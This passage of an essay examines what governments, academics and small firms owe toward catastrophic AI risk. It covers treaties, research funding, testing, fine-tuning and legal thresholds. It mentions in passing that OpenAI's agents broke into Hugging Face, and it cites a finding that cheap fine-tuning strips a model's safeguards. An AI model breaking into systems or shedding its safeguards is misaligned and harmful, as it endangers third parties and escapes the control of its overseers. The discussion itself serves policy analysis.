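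The International Court of Justice set a standard for the climate of using all means reasonably available. Its opinion doesn't apply to AI, and the European court has no authority over the United States. If American law had to meet that standard for AI, voluntary promises would fall short, because Congress could require independent tests and has the money to pay for them.

China hosts frontier developers too, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Druzin and colleagues report that its representative at the 2023 AI Safety Summit called AI technologies "uncertain, unexplainable". China requires companies to assess the security of many public AI services, though with much attention to political content. It has the same duty to outsiders as America, because a model that escapes from a data centre in Hangzhou is as dangerous to the schoolteacher as one that escapes in California.

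### Middle powers

States without a leading developer can still regulate the AI their own people use. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others. Druzin and colleagues criticise it for not directly confronting the risk of extinction. That criticism has been somewhat weaker since August 2025, when the Act began requiring makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks".

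Foreign developers must follow these rules to sell in Europe, and few would give up a market of 450 million people. The mid-sized state has only ten million, so a developer might leave rather than comply. The state would do better to adopt its neighbours' rules than to invent stricter ones alone. It could also help by testing models, as Britain's institute does, since foreign developers may value a public body's tests enough to give it access.

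Middle powers have also started to write treaties. In May 2024 the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, adopted what Druzin and colleagues call the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Governments that ratify it must consider whether any uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban because they are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty doesn't mention extinction, and its terms are general enough to let a government do very little.

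Given its means, the mid-sized state probably has a duty at least to contribute to a joint testing body, publish the results, and plan for an engineered pandemic or a major cyberattack. It can do all of this without permission from Washington. Its pension fund also owns part of the developers, so it can ask their managers difficult questions.

### Poor states

If the government of a country with a GDP of $2,000 a head values a life at about 110 times average income, as the American government does, the figure is $220,000. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth $2,200 a person, or again about 5% of GDP a year over 20 years. By this arithmetic, a poor country should spend the same share of its income on AI safety as a rich one.

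A poor country should not have to spend $100 million on AI safety, because it has better uses for the money. If its clinics can save a child for $5,000, that sum would save 20,000 children whose lives are in danger today, but it would add little to the world's knowledge of AI safety. Human rights law also supports this conclusion. The UN committee's list of threats to life, as quoted by Druzin and colleagues, includes hunger, malaria and extreme poverty, and the European Court of Human Rights says that a duty to protect must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden. The international climate rule of differentiated responsibilities, applied to AI, would also reduce the poor country's share.

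A poor state still has a small duty, and some ways of fulfilling it cost almost nothing. It can report AI-related incidents, take part in negotiations and share what its hospitals learn about an unusual disease. It may also have more influence than its wealth suggests. Simmons & Simmons note that small island developing states led the request for the climate opinion. In 1991, when the science was less certain, Vanuatu's ambassador explained why his country could not wait for proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." A similar group could ask the General Assembly to put a question about AI to the same court.

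Rich states owe help in return to poor states, which would suffer from a danger they did nothing to create. Sharing test results, vaccines and warnings would be a good start.

### Sovereignty, growth and rivals

Sovereignty, which some people say lets a state run its own economy as it likes, is a weak defence for exposing foreigners to danger. Kenyans put at risk by American AI policy can't vote out the government responsible, as Americans can. Some people also object that elected politicians, not judges, should decide how much risk to take. The European Court of Human Rights largely agrees, leaving the choice of means to governments and mainly checking whether they took the danger seriously. But it adds that a policy stops being purely political once it affects people's rights.

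A stronger objection is that regulation would reduce growth. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argues that AI's benefits are certain, that there is no consensus on whether it poses an existential risk, and that regulators should wait until they know more. Waiting is sensible if the first disaster will be small enough to learn from. McGinnis draws on Cass Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle, but Sunstein makes an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, where he favours a large margin of safety, achieved by the cheapest means.

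*'The AI Dilemma'*, a forum post that extends an earlier model by Jones, cites a tentative estimate of a 30% chance that the economy will grow by more than 30% a year for at least ten years before 2100. Ten years of 30% growth would make people almost 14 times as rich. Jones's model estimates how much existential risk people should accept in return for such growth. The post adds that people could pause AI to work on safety, and that the economy might also grow without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

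The cost of a delay depends mostly on how long its effects last. Suppose a one-year pause lowers average income by 5%, or $4,500 a person in a country with a GDP of $90,000 a head. If the economy catches up the following year, the pause has to lower the risk of death by one in 2,200 to be worthwhile. If income stays 5% lower for 20 years, the loss is $90,000 a person, and the pause has to lower the risk by about one in 110. The objection is therefore serious against a long general halt, but much weaker against a safety test that takes a few weeks.

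Governments also say that if they hold back, a rival state will go ahead. The European Court of Human Rights does not accept this kind of excuse for inaction on climate change, but climate change is an easier case because when Switzerland cuts its emissions, the world usually warms slightly less even if other countries do nothing. If the United States paused AI development alone, a less careful country might take the lead, and the danger could grow. A measure that only moves training abroad has no real prospect of reducing the risk, so no state has a duty to adopt it.

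Governments can take many useful measures without falling behind their rivals. Protecting models from theft helps a country keep its lead, and reporting incidents or testing whether a model can help make a pathogen does little to reduce it. Other measures, such as limits on the size of training runs, would make a state lose its lead, and for these its duty is to seek an agreement with its rivals. The International Court of Justice linked the duty to prevent harm to a duty to cooperate because uncoordinated efforts by states may achieve nothing meaningful. A government that cites its rivals as the reason for not slowing down should therefore be able to say what agreement it has offered them.

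## What academics and smaller firms owe

Governments can order companies to test their models, but many of the people who know how to run such tests work at universities, so academics can help mostly by sharing what they know. Smaller firms see what customers do with a model and what goes wrong when it is connected to other systems. They can help mostly by taking care with the products they control.

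### Warning, checking and advising

Suppose a structural engineer on holiday notices cracks in a dam. She didn't build it and nobody pays her to inspect it, but she should phone someone, because she can recognize a danger that the other tourists can't and the call takes a few minutes. AI researchers are sometimes in her position. Their knowledge can give them duties to warn people about dangers they find, to check developers' claims independently, and to advise policymakers.

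Some of these duties take much more work than others. A university laboratory could report a flaw in an afternoon and brief a parliamentary committee in a week, but checking a frontier model properly might occupy three researchers for months. Singer's weak principle easily covers the report and the briefing, but the checking usually needs outside funding.

Experts seem to accept some of this. For *Distribution of responsibility for AI development*, Hedlund and Persson (2025) interviewed people at research institutions, companies, think tanks, consultancies, parliaments and non-governmental organisations about who should steer AI toward safety and democracy. Their answers varied, but influence emerged as an important basis for dividing responsibility. The interviewees had influence over AI themselves, so dividing responsibility this way gives them a share of it. Influence is different from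 knowledge, though, and a brilliant researcher whom nobody listens to may be able to do less than an average one who advises a minister.

A warning can also be wrong. The philosopher Heather Douglas argues in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that scientists should consider what would happen if a claim turned out to be mistaken before they make it. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *L* the loss a warning would prevent if it is, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Warning does more good than harm on average if

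*p* > *F* ÷ (*L* + *F*)

Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 2% chance that a developer's new model can help someone make a nerve agent. A false alarm would cost the developer $1 million in delay, and silence about a real danger would cost $500 million. Speaking up is then justified when the chance of danger is above about 0.2%, so the laboratory should do so. But if it issued a public warning every time its suspicion reached 0.2%, it would raise about 500 false alarms for each true one, and officials would stop reading its warnings.

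An academic lab or smaller firm that thinks it has found a danger in a model can limit the harm of a false alarm by telling the developer first and saying how confident it is. Researchers who find flaws in software often give the company 90 days to fix them before publishing. This works less well for a model that people can download, because the developer can't fix the copies people already have.

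Experts should also correct false reassurance. In 2009 an Italian official told the people of L'Aquila that a series of tremors posed no danger, and days later an earthquake killed 309 people. Courts eventually cleared the six scientists who had advised the authorities. Still, a scientist who knows that nobody can support an official's reassurance should say so in public.

The announcement of one of Hedlund's seminars, Chalmers' *Forward-looking expert responsibility for AI development* (2024), asks whether such responsibility is necessary but democratically undesirable. This worry is serious if experts get to decide, but less so if they only inform. A professor can report as a finding that a model answered 30 of her 100 questions about nerve agents correctly. Whether parliament should ban the model also depends on how much risk people are willing to accept, and her view on that counts no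 more than any other citizen's. She may still recommend a ban, as long as she makes clear that the recommendation is not itself a finding.

### A report by a hundred experts

One way for a government to decide which AI experts to believe is to have many of them write together. More than 100 experts did this for *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how well safeguards work. The report is part of a series that nations asked for at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

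This is a good way to fulfil the duty to advise. Each contributor gives limited time, and a minister gets one document instead of a hundred conflicting letters. Somebody is also answerable for the whole, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives ultimate responsibility to its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report warns that its text need not represent the views of any individual contributor or government.

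Large reports take a long time to produce, however. This one came out in February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it could not cover the break-in. Researchers who learn something urgent should share it before the next edition. No particular expert has to join such a panel, because others can usually take her place, so advising is an imperfect duty for each of them. But if every expert declined, governments would have to rely on the developers' own staff.

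### How much research concerns safety

The stronger claim is that academics' special knowledge should affect what they study. This claim would matter little if safety already had plenty of researchers, so its importance depends on how many there are.

Three recent counts use the titles and abstracts of papers at leading conferences, where AI researchers publish much of their work. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers, and a forum post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, used them to classify 55,794. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched for keywords.

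| Count | Conferences | Safety's share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | Ten, on machine learning, language and AI ethics | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Three, on machine learning | 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 (one conference still to come) |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Leading machine-learning and language conferences | About 9% in 2022, about 12% in 2025 |

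The shares differ mainly because people define safety differently. Chalkidis and Søgaard include hate speech and factual errors, while Silva and Oduro count only work on highly capable systems. The share has grown quickly under every definition. An older analysis, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, used data up to 2023, before much of that growth.

Universities do much of the research on AI safety. In ETO's Research Almanac, which covers 2019 to 2024 and defines safety broadly, eight of the ten organisations with the most safety articles were universities or public research institutes. Carnegie Mellon University came first with 646.

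Very little of the conference work is about catastrophe, though. Of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers, 761 concern interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Only 28, or 1%, concern biological risk, tests for dangerous abilities, models that hide their aims, or ways to stop a model doing harm even if it tries to. In the forum post's count, 101 of 2,328 papers, or 4%, fall into the same four categories. Both counts miss preprints, workshop papers and reports, where much safety research appears, so neither would include METR and Redwood's investigation of the July breach.

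### Whether safety should decide what academics study

One can argue from those numbers that researchers should change topics. Suppose each doubling of the work on a topic adds the same amount of useful knowledge. Then the more papers a topic already has, the less the next one adds. There are 761 papers on interpretability and 28 on the four neglected topics combined, so if the two areas are equally important, the next paper on the neglected topics would add about 27 times as much as the next one on interpretability.

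But interpretability might turn out to be the best way to catch a model that hides its aims, in which case many of the 761 papers are also about the neglected problem. And a researcher who has spent 15 years on interpretability may do more good with her next paper in that field than with a clumsy first attempt at biosecurity.

Academic freedom is the usual objection to a duty to study AI safety. It is a strong argument against forcing researchers to study safety, but it doesn't show that they have no reason to. It lets them choose their questions and publish their answers without permission from a government, a donor or a dean. That protects them from orders, and a moral duty isn't an order. Citizens, similarly, may vote for anyone they like and still have reasons to vote carefully.

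A better version of the objection is that free choice produces better science. In "The Republic of Science" (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi compared scientists to people working together on a jigsaw puzzle, who do best when each watches the others and looks for a piece that fits. If a thousand researchers moved to the same safety problem because an official told them to, many would write poor papers and nobody would pursue unusual ideas. This is a convincing argument against central planning, but researchers who choose freely in the way Polanyi describes would still look for gaps, including dangers that others have neglected.

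Porter and colleagues propose that a responsibility assigned as part of a role should be clear, suited to the context and in proportion to the need, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. A duty to report serious flaws when one finds them does well on all four criteria. A duty to study whatever reduces catastrophic risk most is unclear, because experts disagree about what that is. It can also conflict with other duties. For example, a professor who drops her old subject may leave her current doctoral students without a competent supervisor.

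Academics also have less freedom to choose than the objection assumes. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that the US National Science Foundation's funding rate for applications fell from 26% to 19% in the 2025 financial year. They observe that when promotion depends on grants, academics may reasonably study what is fundable instead of what they think is most important. Funders who want more work on neglected dangers can offer money for it without ordering anyone to do it.

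Researchers also dispute whose safety counts. Silva and Oduro found that none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities, although other papers show that filters for toxic language work badly for speakers of African American English. They argue that the field treats harm to some people as catastrophe and harm to others as mere bias. Chalkidis and Søgaard complain of a different gap, having found no papers at the main conferences on whether people lose skills by relying on AI, and only two on addiction to it.

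Neither complaint shows that catastrophic risk deserves less work, and an academic who studies a present injustice instead is not failing in her duty. Silva and Oduro found that just 0.8% of the safety papers used evidence from deployed systems and 0.4% audited one. This matters even for people who care only about catastrophe, because a researcher who only runs standard tests on models would probably never have found the proxy flaw behind the July breach.

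Academics in relevant fields should consider catastrophic AI risk when they choose research topics. They should have some reason for working on something else, but enjoying another subject and being good at it can be reason enough.

### Access and computing power

In a 2024 survey cited by Allen and Taufer, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs, the chips that run AI models, at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. A training run that uses 100,000 chips for a month would take more than 2,000 years on four. Academics have no duty to do what their lack of computing power makes impossible, such as training a frontier-sized model with better safeguards to see whether the safeguards work.

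The shortage of computing power varies. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found that papers that used more computing power tended to get more citations, but saw no strong link between computing power and whether researchers worked in universities or industry. That may be because they looked at published research, which leaves out projects abandoned for lack of chips.

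Testing someone else's model takes far fewer chips than building one, but it requires the developer's permission. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers still decide how much outsiders can see, and most outsiders get only the access an ordinary paying customer has. Government institutes and a few non-profits have had deeper access. Others face strict limits on how many questions they can ask. They also have to work with models that change during a test, which can leave them with incomplete results for two different models.

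Universities can be an obstacle too. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or computing power. Nine stated clearly who could apply, but the public terms of eight or nine did not establish that a researcher could start the intended work without further action by her university. Lavinda, a chemist, had won a 25-seat workspace herself. Her university required staff to ask the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. Eighteen days after asking, she had no substantive answer.

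The evidence is thin because the count includes unclear cases as well as confirmed obstacles, two rounds of coding often gave different results, and Lavinda's experience is one case at one university. But if something like this is common, some of the duty falls on administrators. Persson and Hedlund suggest that institutions may have a responsibility to enable individuals to act responsibly. A university could start by naming one person to decide on such requests within two weeks.

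### Industry money

*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2021 the US government set aside $1.5 billion for academic AI research outside defence, and that Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. It also reports evidence that this already affects what safety researchers investigate. Chalkidis and Søgaard go further, saying that industry has captured academic research, so that universities mostly examine and improve the companies' products. They admit that their explanation relies heavily on their own perception.

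Authorship partly shows how much AI developers influence safety research. The forum post found Google DeepMind staff on 107 of its 2,328 safety papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51. Together that is at most 232 papers, or about a tenth. The post estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations, which hardly changes the result. So the three companies do not write most of the safety research at these conferences. But a developer can also influence a paper through a grant, free access or the hope of a job, and nobody has counted the papers influenced in these ways.

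A university laboratory may keep its free access to one developer's models, because without that access the researchers could check very little. But the laboratory should disclose what it received and from whom, and it should refuse any contract that lets the developer veto publication. If the developer won't grant access without a veto, the researchers may still help it find faults, but they shouldn't call the result an independent check.

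### Findings that make AI more capable

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two short clips of its movements looked better. They wanted a safe way to give machines goals that are hard to write down. The same technique later helped make ChatGPT pleasant to use, and ChatGPT's success helped start the current race between developers. An academic who studies how to make models follow instructions reliably could also add to that race.

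Published research can also help criminals. If a laboratory publishes a way to get past a model's safeguards, developers can repair them, but criminals may use the method first.

Academics still have good reason to publish test results and reports of failures, which usually help defenders more than attackers, and they can leave out the dangerous details. A laboratory that tests a model's knowledge of nerve agents, for example, can publish the score and withhold the questions. The case for caution is strongest when a finding would speed up the training of more powerful models and its use for safety is speculative.

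Academic freedom does little to exempt researchers from the duty not to endanger others. Ethics committees already stop researchers from running dangerous experiments on volunteers, and in 1974 leading biologists called on their colleagues to pause some recombinant DNA experiments until they had agreed on safety rules. This duty is also stricter than any duty to work on a useful topic.

Most of the views discussed so far would support a minimum duty for academics who know about AI. They should report serious dangers they come across, be honest about how sure they are, disclose their ties to developers, and think before publishing anything that could add to the risk. Whether they must also change their research, or turn down industry money when they have no other source, is disputed.

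### Firms that only use AI

Most small firms that use AI did not build any of it. A bakery with 12 employees that uses a chatbot to answer customers' emails is in almost the same position as the schoolteacher.

A firm that deploys AI in its operations or products can add to the risk. Suppose a 40-person logistics company wants an AI agent to reschedule deliveries. The agent only needs to read the timetable and send messages, but setting up separate permissions would take a day, so an employee gives it the administrator's password for the whole network. If the agent misbehaves or a criminal tricks it, it could now shut down every warehouse the company runs and perhaps reach its customers' systems.

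At a minimum, smaller firms that use an AI system should give it only the access it needs, keep a record of what it does, be able to switch it off, and report serious incidents to the developer and the authorities. This takes little work, and a bakery can do its part in an hour. People disagree about whether small firms must also choose the more careful developer when the careless one charges less, and a business like a bakery usually can't tell which developer is more careful.

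### When a modified model becomes the firm's own

The duties of a 30-person firm that fine-tunes a free model for chemical manufacturers are harder to determine. If the firm modifies the model enough, it has created a new one and takes on a creator's duties.

One answer depends on how much computing the firm did. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally counts as the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If training the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations (basic calculations), the firm would have to use more than 10²⁵ to count as the provider. A small fine-tuning job might take 10²⁰, a hundred-thousandth of that threshold.

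However, a modification that takes little effort can still be dangerous. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, reports that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, overcame its safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless data could also weaken the safeguards, though to a lesser extent. A well-meaning firm could therefore make a model more dangerous without noticing, while staying far below the Commission's threshold.

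A better moral test compares the risk before and after a firm modifies a model. Suppose one in 10,000 attempts to get useful help with a nerve agent succeeds with the original model, and 100 in 10,000 succeed with the firm's version. The firm created the added risk of 99 in 10,000. If the rate had stayed at one in 10,000, the firm would be selling somebody else's model without having created a new danger, however much computing power it had used.

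The original developer is still responsible for the 99, because it released a model whose safeguards can be removed for a few cents and could foresee that somebody would remove them. Some criminals could have done this to the free model themselves, but the firm's finished product also helps those who lack the skill, and the firm's technical documents may have added chemistry knowledge that the original model lacked.

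The firm can apply this test only if it measures both versions. So, at minimum, it must check whether its changes have weakened the safeguards or added a dangerous ability, and it must not sell a version that fails. Nearly every view, including the libertarian one, supports this because it is a duty not to harm people. People disagree about how thorough the check must be and whether the firm must look for dangers unrelated to chemistry.

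### Firms that sell safety

Some small firms test models, write filters or certify that products are safe. They have duties too, even though reducing risk is already their business, because certifying an unsafe product can do more harm than not certifying it, since it leads others to be less careful.

An AI developer usually chooses and pays whoever tests its models. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the banks' own securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. An AI tester that fails too many models may lose customers to a more lenient one. If a regulator assigned testers to developers and set the fee in advance, testers would have much less reason to be lenient.

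Testers can also mislead people without lying. Suppose a firm asks a model 300 dangerous questions, chosen at random from those that users might ask, and the model refuses them all. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* trials without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3 ÷ *n*, which is 1% here. If users ask such questions 10,000 times a day, a 1% rate would mean 100 dangerous answers daily. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the firm would need to ask three million questions and have them all refused. Even that would not be enough, because criminals don't choose their questions at random.

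At a minimum, a firm that tests AI models owes the public an accurate account of what it tested, what access it had and who paid. If a model refused 300 questions, the firm should report that rather than call the model safe. The main dispute is whether it may keep a customer's bad result confidential. Confidentiality encourages developers to submit their models for testing, and lawyers offer it to their clients. But if a tester learns that a model already on sale can help someone kill thousands of people, its duty to warn outweighs the contract.

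### The case for exempting small firms

Suppose a law requires every company that sells an AI model to write a safety plan, hire an outside tester and file reports, and complying costs $500,000 a year regardless of the company's size. That is 10% of revenue for a firm with revenue of $5 million, but only 0.01% for one with revenue of $5 billion. If the smaller firm's profit was 8% of its revenue before the law, it would now lose money.

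Such a firm might close or sell itself to a large rival, and other firms would never start. Large firms would then face fewer competitors, which is what Sacks meant by regulatory capture, and society would lose useful products that pose no catastrophic danger. Persson and Hedlund, writing about responsibility in general, think that no way of dividing it will work if the people who must live with it consider it grossly unfair. A small firm that pays a thousand times as large a share of its revenue as a large rival has an obvious reason to consider the division unfair.

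But a small firm can create a large risk. People accept this in other industries. A restaurant with three employees must keep its chicken cold, and a small airline must maintain its engines as carefully as a large one. Suppose the chemical firm's model adds a one in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. That is 0.1 expected deaths, or a loss of $500,000 at $5 million per life. Tests that removed the whole danger would therefore be worth up to $500,000, whatever the firm's revenue.

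Revenue does matter for deciding who pays for the tests and how to make them cheaper. If 100 small firms fine-tune the same model, they could share one $500,000 set of tests at $5,000 each, then spend perhaps another $10,000 each testing their own versions. The original developer could also supply the tests for free, which seems fair because it released a model that others will alter, or the state could pay. Exempting firms from paperwork is easy to defend if their products add no serious danger, but they should still have to check for danger, because otherwise nobody knows which firms qualify.

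### Where the law draws the line

Legislators have tried to identify the dangerous companies by computing power, revenue or both. The European Union's AI Act uses the computing power used to train a model, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use the company's revenue. New York's legislature first passed a version that covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power, but the state has since amended it to follow California's law more closely.

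| Law | Computing power used in training | Size of the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes "systemic risk" | No minimum |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |

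The thresholds for computing power already leave out nearly every small firm. Suppose a rented chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations then costs about $140 million, and one of 10²⁵ about $14 million, so a firm with $5 million in revenue cannot afford either.

The revenue threshold therefore makes a difference mainly for rich companies that don't sell much yet. A start-up that had raised $2 billion from investors and spent $200 million of it on one training run might have no revenue. It would escape the heaviest duties in California and New York, although it could easily afford them and its model could be as dangerous as anyone's. New York's original test would have covered it, as the European test does. If the aim is to spare companies that can't pay, legislators should look at what a company spends as well as what it earns.

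Computing power is a flawed measure too, because the amount needed for a given ability can fall over time. If it falls by two-thirds every year, a training run of 10²⁵ operations will be enough in a little over two years to produce a model that takes 10²⁶ today. A company could then match today's frontier models and stay below the American thresholds. A fixed threshold also encourages developers to train models just below it. Regulators could instead test what models can do, and use computing power only to decide which ones to test first.

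None of the three laws puts its main frontier duties on the 30-person firm, even if its model can help someone make a nerve agent, because the firm's computing power and revenue are much too small. Other laws, such as those on product liability, may still apply, but mostly after somebody has been hurt. Until legislators find an inexpensive way to cover dangerous modifications, the duty to check before selling is a moral one that the firm has to enforce on itself. Its customers can help by asking for the results before they buy.
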